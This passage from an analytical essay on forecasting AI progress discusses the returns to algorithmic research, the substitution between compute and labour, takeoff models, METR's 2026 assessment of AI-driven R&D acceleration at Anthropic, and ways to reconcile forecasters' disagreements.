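The history of AI gives another reason to doubt a strongly negative ρ. A commenter on Davidson's essay estimated that compute for experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while the labour devoted to frontier research had grown by three or four. When ρ is negative, a fixed amount of either input limits the benefit of adding more of the other. If ρ were −0.4, extra compute should have become nearly useless by now, unless it was extremely scarce at the start, yet companies spend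 most of their research budgets on it.

### Counting experiments instead of operations

Researchers need compute to run experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Both inputs to research then grow with A, so F also grows in proportion to A, whatever the value of ρ, and the acceleration again sustains itself whenever λ/β is above 1.

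Sceptics can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, because small models don't show whether an idea will work in a large one. If each such experiment uses 1% as much compute as a company's largest training run, the number the company can run is 100 times its compute for experiments divided by the compute for its largest run. Better algorithms don't change this number, because they increase the effective compute of the experiments and the largest run by the same factor. If compute for experiments triples each year while compute for the largest run grows fivefold, the number of near-frontier experiments falls by 40% a year.

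This version of the objection fits the past better, since the number of near-frontier experiments has changed far less than the amount of compute. It also fits Josephson's finding that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and test. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years without algorithmic progress slowing. But the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period, which may have made up for the drop in experiments.

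Whitfill and Wu tried to determine which version is right, using 27 yearly observations of staff, wages and compute that they collected for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that can easily replace labour with compute should buy much more compute per researcher. Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, which implies a ceiling.

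When compute is measured by its raw amount, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 2.58, which means that one can easily replace the other. Counting near-frontier experiments instead gives a σ of −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers does not help without more experiments. The first result implies that AI labour could speed up progress on a fixed number of chips, and the second implies that it could not.

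Neither result is solid. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of their training compute. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" because of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. That would mean experiments used nine times as much compute as final runs, not a third as much, though the two categories may be defined differently there.

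The first result isn't robust either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, though 1 is within the margin of error.

How much it matters to a forecast whether ρ is −0.2 or 0 depends on how much labour AI adds. Davidson argues that it makes little difference until total labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. Under the formula, that holds for the first tenfold increase in labour, which multiplies research effort by 2.8 if ρ is −0.2 and by 3.2 if it is 0. But at a thousandfold increase, the lower value already gives only a third as much research effort. He puts the chance of an explosion at 10–40%, defining it as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

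### When people still do some of the research

AI will do some of the research long before it does all of it, and during that time both the number of human researchers and the supply of chips will limit progress. If AI has automated half of all research tasks, researchers can concentrate on the other half. If more work on one task can't make up for less work on another, research then goes at most twice as fast, however quickly AI does its share. With 90% of tasks automated, it goes at most ten times as fast.

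Tadepalli's paper uses a less strict assumption from *GATE*, that doing more of one task partly makes up for doing less of another. This raises the limits to about 6 times at 50% automation and 370 times at 90%. For the acceleration to sustain itself, AI must take over the remaining tasks fast enough and become cheap enough to run in large numbers. If AI becomes cheaper but learns no new tasks, the tasks people still do limit the pace, and if it learns new tasks without becoming cheaper, the same number of AI researchers is spread over more work.

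Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast AI takes over tasks. He finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, and that the returns on the automation side are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. The returns on the cost side are 1.07, as listed in the table of returns. When he drew values at random from the ranges for his inputs, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases, which he warns is not the probability of an explosion.

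The estimate for task automation is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that METR's tasks resemble the work of AI researchers and that AI can do every task up to a certain length. Internal success rates at OpenAI and Google suggest that real research tasks are harder than benchmark tasks of the same length. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and a shortage could stop an acceleration that his conditions allow.

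### Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy also divides research into tasks, but covers research on chips as well as on software. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) summarises it, the share of tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute. The amount of research done depends on that share and on the compute available for running AI workers and experiments. The law of research gives the resulting improvement in software, which raises effective compute and so lets AI do more of the tasks.

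The result therefore depends on the gap in effective compute between AI that can do a fifth of the tasks and AI that can do all of them. With Davidson's factor of 10,000 and tenfold growth a year, crossing the gap takes four years if AI doesn't speed up research. A simple example with a speedup assumes that software provides half of this growth, measured in factors of ten, and that each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another fifth of the tasks. If research speeds up as much as the strict limit allows, software progress is 1.25 times as fast with one fifth of the tasks automated, and 1.67, 2.5 and 5 times as fast with two, three and four fifths automated. Crossing the gap then takes about two and a half years.

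In such a model, progress accelerates gradually, starting well before full automation, which is why Davidson's date for AGI was about ten years earlier than Cotra's. *GATE*, a similar model, gives 2034 with its median settings. Both results rely on a guess about how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating the first fifth of research tasks to automating the last, because nobody has observed this gap.

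### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model divides AI research into two skills, coding and research taste. Research taste is the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The model first extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate when AI can do all of a company's coding. It then estimates how long AI will take to match the research taste of the best human researcher, at which point AI can do all AI research. Finally, it estimates how fast AI improves after that.

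Automated coding speeds up research less and less as the company runs short of compute for experiments, as in the formula with a negative ρ. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable. In the formula, taste multiplies F, so a ceiling on F doesn't limit the gains from better taste. This is why the group expects better taste to be the main driver of any intelligence explosion.

In the fastest simulations, improvements in taste alone are enough to make each doubling of capability quicker than the last. This happens if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the law of research with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, each doubling of efficiency would have to make every experiment at least 59% more valuable. There is very little evidence on whether AI can improve taste that quickly, and the group says many of its settings are intuitive guesses.

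In some simulations, superintelligence arrives within months of AI matching the best human researcher, while in others the feedback loop fades until the company gets more chips. With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of full coding automation and a 43% chance within three years. He raises these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's contribution to making chips and to the wider economy. Kokotajlo writes that he trusts the model less on the speed of this last stage than on the timing of earlier stages.

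### A threshold for current AI

Both of those models need assumptions about how AI will do research in the future. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities:

returns to research × (gain in research effort per gain in capability) × (gain in capability per gain in algorithmic efficiency)

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without more people or chips. They set the returns at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that capability, measured on the ECI, rises 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of e, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. The loop sustains itself if each ECI point adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7,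 so switching to it would need to increase Anthropic's research effort by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

The comparison with actual progress is rough. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic staff surveyed about another recent model reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% per point over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a gain in engineers' productivity overstates the gain in total research effort. They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

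A loop below the threshold can still matter for a forecast. At 9% per point, the product is about 0.56, so each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain 56% as large, and so on. If the product stayed at 0.56, algorithmic progress would eventually be about 2.3 times as fast as it would be from growth in staff and chips alone.

The conclusion also depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the returns rise to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. The threshold might fall less than that, because the same rise in the ECI would then come from a larger increase in effective compute, which would probably lower the figure of 6.5 too. In the note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

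An acceleration could also be temporary or limited to some tasks. Suppose two parts of training each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that part's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. AI may also get much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, including much of the work on algorithms, while improving slowly at other tasks. If so, a forecaster whose milestone requires broad ability should expect less from AI that does AI research than one whose milestone is automated programming.

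Cunningham and colleagues describe a slower loop that runs through the economy. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. Holding compute fixed leaves this out, so a loop too weak to sustain itself on existing chips might still sustain itself over several years of investment.

### P and Q with automated research

Without automation, P and Q both expect a milestone 120 points away in 8 years, although P credits software with only 5 of the 15 index points a year and Q credits it with 10. Now suppose that AI reaches the automation threshold 30 points from today, where it does enough research to double the pace of software progress. The pace then doubles again at every further 30 points, while compute grows as before:

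| Points gained | Pace of software progress | P's forecast | Q's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | As now | 30 ÷ (10 + 5) = 2 years | 30 ÷ (5 + 10) = 2 years |
| 30 to 60 | 2 times | 30 ÷ (10 + 10) = 1.5 years | 30 ÷ (5 + 20) = 1.2 years |
| 60 to 90 | 4 times | 30 ÷ (10 + 20) = 1 year | 30 ÷ (5 + 40) = 0.67 years |
| 90 to 120 | 8 times | 30 ÷ (10 + 40) = 0.6 years | 30 ÷ (5 + 80) = 0.35 years |
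| Total | | 5.1 years | 4.2 years |

P and Q now disagree because automation multiplies only software's contribution, which Q thinks is twice as large as P does. The effect is much smaller for a nearer milestone. At 60 points, P's forecast falls from 4 years to 3.5 and Q's to 3.2.

Each doubling in the table is a doubling of the pace of progress after allowing for ideas getting harder to find, so research effort has to more than double each time. If the same assumption held beyond 120 points, the index would exceed any finite level before the end of year 6. The assumption therefore describes a self-sustaining loop, which Cunningham and colleagues don't think exists yet.

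A shortage of compute for experiments might cap the pace of software progress. If the cap were twice the present pace, as it is when ρ is −1, P would need 6.5 years to reach the milestone and Q would need 5.6. A cap of eight times the present pace or more, which corresponds to any ρ above about −0.33, would make no difference, because the pace doesn't exceed that level before the milestone. For a milestone at this distance, a forecaster therefore needs to know how quickly research speeds up below the cap, but not whether the cap is 32 times the present pace or there is no cap at all.

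Automation also makes a slowdown in training compute less important. When people did all the research, halving the growth of training compute after year 4 delayed P by two years and Q by about ten months. With automation, it delays P by about two months and Q by a few days. But if research needs growing amounts of compute for experiments, the slowdown also weakens the loop, and both forecasts move back towards 8 years.

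The position of the automation threshold has a larger effect. If the pace of software progress first doubles at 60 points instead of 30, and again at 90, P takes 6.5 years and Q takes 5.9. If AI has already reached the threshold, so that the pace doubles immediately and again every 30 points, P takes 3.4 years and Q takes 2.4.

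## Checking whether AI research is already speeding up

P's and Q's dates depend so much on whether AI has already reached the automation threshold that forecasters need a way to tell whether it is already speeding up research. The best sign would be a lasting change in the rate of progress that growth in compute, staff and data doesn't explain.

A lasting speed-up is hard to recognise early because a one-off jump can look the same at first. Suppose an index that has been rising 15 points a year gains 21 in one year. The extra 6 points could come from one unusually good model or from a lasting increase in pace. The difference would appear only in the second year, when the index would gain 15 points if the old pace resumed and 21 if the faster pace continued.

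Steady growth in an input can't explain a change in the pace of AI progress. If training compute grows fivefold every year, it adds about the same number of points to a capability score each year, so it would have to grow faster to speed up progress. The same is true of staff, experiments and data.

Progress can also speed up because people discover a better method, so a forecaster who finds an acceleration still has to find its cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

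### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, released on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, training compute in each area, staff numbers, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

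METR's main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. That range is their judgement after seeing the internal evidence, not a statistical result.

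The estimate depends partly on models the public can't use. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

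The estimate also depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. But 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice and makes podcasts about AI risk, notes that almost every version of METR's analysis still gave about 2.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and a rough calculation supports this. *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (dprkay, 2026), puts the current trend at about 29 AECI points a year, so the earlier trend was about 15. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points on the ECI. If the same holds for the AECI, the extra 14 points would require a further 8.6-fold increase every year. Training compute that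 had been growing fivefold a year would have to grow more than 40-fold.

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 0.72 of the additional 0.9, and Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR thinks other causes probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

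Part of the case for 80% is that other explanations fit less well. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but 80,000 Hours reports that they don't explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits, because progress sped up around when Claude, Anthropic's AI model, became able to write code for hours on its own. One researcher told METR that colleagues had found promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". But staff said that AI mainly helps people do research and contributes little entirely on its own.

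METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. Its results also don't settle whether the feedback loop sustains itself, since a loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress.

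For a forecaster, the acceleration of software progress matters more than the overall figure. If compute contributes as many points a year as before, software progress must have sped up by more than the total. Applying several estimates of Anthropic's acceleration to P's and Q's 15 points a year gives:

| Overall pace compared with before | Points a year | Software progress on P's weights | Software progress on Q's weights |
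|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 19.5 | 1.9 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast |
| 1.4 times | 21 | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.9 times | 28.5 | 3.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 3 times | 45 | 7 times | 4 times |

P credits compute with most of the earlier progress, so P has to infer a larger change in software than Q does from the same index.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated the speedup at less than a factor of 2. METR analysed the company's private figures and got 1.97, according to 80,000 Hours.

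METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

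Anthropic has since moved towards METR's view. A few days before the study came out, it said in a filing for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the definition in its rules, according to the newsletter Hyperdimensional. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models.

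The threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, so METR's headline figure can't be compared with it directly. On METR's central estimates, AI alone raises the pace by a factor of only about 1.7 (1 + 0.72). METR's range includes factors above 2, and the next models might also more than double the pace.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote on the day of METR's release that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He added that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his promise that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands relative to its safety rules.

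### Other explanations for the acceleration

The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that part of the acceleration is a one-time jump. Anthropic trained Mythos, its largest type of model, with much more compute than earlier ones, and larger training runs usually bring a jump in ability. According to 80,000 Hours, allowing for this jump reduces the acceleration to about 1.4. This is consistent with METR's finding about compute, because training compute can grow at a steady average rate even if it increases in large steps.

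dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one. Both that and Ord's figure still leave some acceleration. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

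Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the pace of OpenAI's progress on the ordinary ECI also roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so each company had a single doubling. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, because they were not good enough in 2024. Anthropic's might likewise come from large-scale reinforcement learning that it adopted later.

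METR accepts that catching up could explain why the acceleration looks smaller when compared with other companies' models. It also suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its models less closely to the benchmarks than its rivals did. Karthik Tadepalli, the GovAI economist who estimated the returns to research, tried to check the explanation with public data. According to 80,000 Hours, he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but told readers he ended up convinced.

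The next year of data should be more informative. nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic has now caught up and sets the frontier itself. If its fast progress came from copying what others had done, that progress should slow now that there is less to copy. If it came from the late arrival of reinforcement learning, the pace could stay high for as long as Anthropic can keep expanding that kind of training.

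METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 20 AECI points a year instead of 15, the current pace of 29 would be only 1.45 times as fast as normal. This objection overlaps with the argument about catching up, because a company that adopts a major advance late has a slow period before it and a fast one after. A forecaster who lowers the estimate separately for each objection will count the same effect twice.

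Rising spending is harder to assess. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes Hyperdimensional, notes that METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. Anthropic also uses much compute to run AI agents that write code, design experiments and produce data, and every leading company has greatly expanded this use of compute. Ball reports that sceptics of the study include David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. Some sceptics point out that Anthropic's spending on compute appears to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

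Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic's spending on compute allow a rough check. They imply that spending grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025 and has grown about fivefold a year since then. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate rose by about a sixth, which is too little to double the pace of progress by itself. But the totals include serving customers, so growth in research compute could have sped up more.

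Ball's point matters even if METR is right about the cause. Companies pay for AI research labour by paying for the compute to run agents, so higher spending on agents is part of how AI speeds up research. But if the faster pace depends on agent budgets multiplying every year, it will weaken when those budgets stop growing. Ball therefore sees AI as one input to its own improvement, "bounded by the capital its builders can marshal". He finds almost no evidence that AI plans and carries out the development of its successors.

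In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that even if AI is improving faster at mathematics and coding, its progress in most other jobs may be much slower. METR too lists the AECI's focus on checkable tasks as a reason it might overestimate the acceleration. OpenAI's and Google's internal task lengths suggest that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real research, but Naam notes that Anthropic has not released comparable data.

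The index may also miss some progress, since METR says that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. For example, scores on mathematics tests have not begun rising much faster, even though AI has recently helped solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. An index can't register much improvement on tests where models already score near the maximum. METR's result is fairly direct evidence for forecasts of automated programming, but much weaker evidence about when AI could choose research directions well.

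The redactions make all these objections harder to resolve. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including, according to 80,000 Hours, most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A forecaster would need these details to divide Anthropic's progress among compute, data and algorithms.

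McCandlish acknowledges that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence, but it admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Mowshowitz says the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But both METR's and Anthropic's researchers remain unsure how to combine the redacted evidence, much of which has several plausible interpretations. The doubling is therefore the opinion of well-informed experts, and it deserves less weight than a measurement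 that others could repeat.

### What employees say about their own productivity

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR estimates. In informal polls in October, those using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual gains don't translate into equal gains for the whole company.

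People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but METR (2026) reports that their tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). In a later trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning developers and 4% less for new recruits, but neither result clearly differs from zero. The true gain could be much larger, because the trial missed developers who were unwilling to work without AI and tasks that participants did not want to do without it.

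Survey questions can also measure the wrong thing. In a survey from May, METR (2026) asked people separately how much AI increased the speed of their work and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value. Someone who uses AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take has worked faster, but nine of the charts may be of little use. Respondents estimated a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, around the time that METR's first trial found that AI slowed programmers down.

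Anthropic's own surveys have similar problems. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) said the survey cited there provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample, its broad answer categories and the framing of its question. In a separate survey in March, the median answer was a fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a literal fourfold gain in productivity very unlikely. It would require AI to help as much as if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking.

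Even a correct figure for individual productivity would overstate the effect on AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a large speedup in engineering makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to algorithmic progress, and algorithmic progress is perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress.

### How much code AI writes

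The share of code that AI writes is easier to measure, but it soon stops being informative. Thomas Kwa of METR notes that AI probably wrote most of Anthropic's code by late 2025, when each contributor produced about 2.5 times as much as before. By the second quarter of 2026, output had more than tripled again, to 8 times the old level, but the share had little room left to rise. The share also doesn't measure how much time people spent specifying and checking the code.

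The volume of code has no such ceiling, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the company's eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa tried to work out what the figure implies, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his analysis.

He started by assuming that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else. A standard economic formula then gives

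gain in research output = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding.

The formula assumes that more code can partly make up for less of other work. The estimated rise in total output hardly changes if this substitution is harder or easier than assumed. If it is much harder, researchers gain little from extra code and spend more time on other work. To produce eight times as much code in the remaining time, they must be coding about 23 times as fast, and their total output rises 2.75-fold. If code is a good substitute for other work, they spend most of their time coding, so they need to code only about five times as fast, and their total output rises 2.9-fold.

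The result is much more sensitive to how much the code is worth. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers wrote roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI-written code takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, Anthropic's real increase is 4.4-fold. Kwa also assumes that AI speeds up routine code more than important code, which gives a 1.8- to 2.1-fold gain in research output.

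Researchers may also ask for tools they would not have bothered to write by hand, or spend more time coding because AI makes it fun. But a 1.3-fold gain in the rest of their work would raise the basic estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5. He thinks longer code explains little of the increase since late 2025, because AI already wrote most of the code by then and its style has not changed much.

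To compare this with METR's study, a forecaster has to convert researchers' productivity into the pace of research. Kwa cites a rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that the pace rises as labour to the power of 0.55, because experiments also need compute. Under this rule, a 2.5-fold gain in researchers' productivity makes research about 1.7 times as fast. If the 12-fold gain from the October polls were real, research would be going almost four times as fast.

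METR's central estimates imply something in between. If the index rises 28.5 points a year and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, software progress is 2.4 times as fast as it would be without AI on P's weights, and 1.9 times as fast on Q's. By Greenblatt's rule, that would require researchers to be about 4.9 times as productive on P's weights and 3.1 times as productive on Q's. Kwa's estimate for the spring is lower than either, but Anthropic's models and code output had been improving quickly, so a roughly threefold gain by October is plausible. A nearly fivefold gain would mean that the productivity gain had almost doubled within half a year. METR's estimate therefore fits the code data more easily if software already produced most of the progress, as Q believes, or if the true acceleration is closer to 1.4.

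## Finding where two forecasters part

P and Q differ only in how they divide past progress between compute and software. Real forecasters differ in more ways than that, and they rarely set out their assumptions side by side. Someone who wants to know why two published dates disagree has to reconstruct both forecasts and compare them piece by piece:

1. Check that both forecasters mean the same milestone. One may mean AI that could do a job and the other AI that does it, and one date may hold only on some condition.
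2. Write down each forecaster's weights for the inputs, growth rates, compute requirement and view of how capability rises with effective compute.
3. Note when each expects an input to reach a limit, and when each expects AI to pass the automation threshold.
4. Put one forecaster's assumptions into the other's forecast, one at a time, and record how far each moves the date.
5. Do the same in the other direction.
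6. Find something observable, preferably soon, that the two expect to turn out differently.

The fifth step is there because the order of the swaps affects how many years each assumption appears to add. Suppose one forecaster puts the milestone 60 index points away and expects 15 points a year, which gives 4 years. Another puts it 120 points away and expects 7.5 points a year, which gives 16. Starting from the first forecast, changing the distance adds 4 years, and then changing the pace adds 8. In the opposite order, the pace adds 4 years and the distance 8. Here each change doubles the wait in either order, so comparing ratios instead of years removes the dependence on order. Once a forecast includes limits or automation, even the ratios depend on the order.

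If making all the swaps together still leaves much of the gap, the forecasters disagree about the model itself, as most of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament apparently did.

### Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil in 2023

In 2023, Oliver Habryka moderated a three-hour written dialogue between Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. He asked when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

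All three were answering the same question, so the milestone explains little. Nor do the growth rates. Erdil guessed that better algorithms doubled effective compute each year, more slowly than developers were adding compute, and the other two endorsed that. (Kokotajlo also credited algorithms with about half of past progress, which is more than a yearly doubling would imply.)

Kokotajlo and Cotra differed mainly about the compute requirement, which he put a few orders of magnitude lower. Cotra's original model had assumed a lot of compute-intensive training on long tasks. Kokotajlo thought developers could train mostly on short tasks, perhaps 100 trillion predictions of what comes next, and add a relatively small number of long ones, at most 100 million tasks lasting 12 days each. By 2023 Cotra largely agreed, but she thought models were still bad at learning new skills from a few examples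 and at coping with unusual inputs, and that making up for this would take more scale and tinkering.

That difference mattered more because of what the three called a compute overhang. Developers had been spending far less than they could afford, so they could quickly buy much more compute from existing suppliers. Cotra expected training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. After that, growth would depend on new data centres and chip factories. She gave a 25% chance that AI would reach the milestone before then, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

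A rough calculation shows how the overhang widens the gap between the two forecasts. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms double its effect each year, so effective compute grows tenfold a year. After four years, only better chips add compute, which then grows about 1.5-fold a year, and effective compute grows threefold a year. Kokotajlo's 4 years then corresponds to a requirement of 10,000 times the 2023 level, and Cotra's 13 years to a requirement about 20,000 times higher than Kokotajlo's. Without the slowdown, the same difference in requirements would separate their forecasts by a little over four years instead of nine.

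The overhang seems to have lasted longer than Cotra expected. If the cost of the largest training run has kept rising 3.5-fold a year from $61 million in 2023, it was about $2.6 billion in 2026.

Erdil disagreed with Cotra mostly because he was unsure of Davidson's takeoff model. He gave a 50% chance that the model, or something like it, captured most of what mattered, and said that if he were sure of it he would more or less agree with Cotra. Otherwise he saw no clear path to such AI and expected it to take much longer. He gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years. Removing his doubt about the model therefore moves his date more than any other swap, from 40 years to about 13. Changing his growth rates would affect only the half of his forecast that relies on them.

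They also disagreed about how to allow for unexpected delays. Erdil would multiply the expected wait, while Kokotajlo would add about three years to it. Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but that nobody halves the slope of a well-established trend to allow for such errors. He had doubled his own estimate, from two years to four, because it rested on imagined steps. The distinction is reasonable, but it helps only if the trend reaches the milestone, and no measured trend in 2023 did.

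To find out what evidence would change their minds, Kokotajlo sketched a fast scenario in stages. Each of them then gave a probability of AGI by 2027, supposing that events had followed the scenario up to that point:

| Latest stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a bigger model that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: an assistant that works in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
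| Early 2025: plays some new games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: AI company researchers about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does basically all the AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Up to the late-2025 stage, Kokotajlo's odds rise 9-fold, Cotra's 12-fold and Erdil's about 7-fold. The three would respond to this evidence in much the same way, and they differ mostly because they start from different odds. At the next stage, Erdil's odds rise 44-fold while the others' double. He had read that stage as AI running a whole laboratory, and said his probability would be far below 95% if the AI did only the research. Even in this careful exercise, one of the largest differences came partly from an unclear milestone.

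Cotra and Erdil named the same missing ability, transfer, which means using what one has learned in one setting to cope with a very different one. Cotra proposed testing whether an AI trained on some kinds of video game could become decent at a completely new kind after about an hour of play. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would move him substantially towards her view. Kokotajlo did not think AI needed transfer in order to speed up research.

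In a later comment, Kokotajlo described an observation that might distinguish his forecast from Erdil's. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't program but has many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He expected AI to be able to build and run most of them for him within 4 years, and by his account Erdil thought it would probably take more than 15. This is a good test because it involves real work and the two dates are far enough apart that a small delay wouldn't matter.

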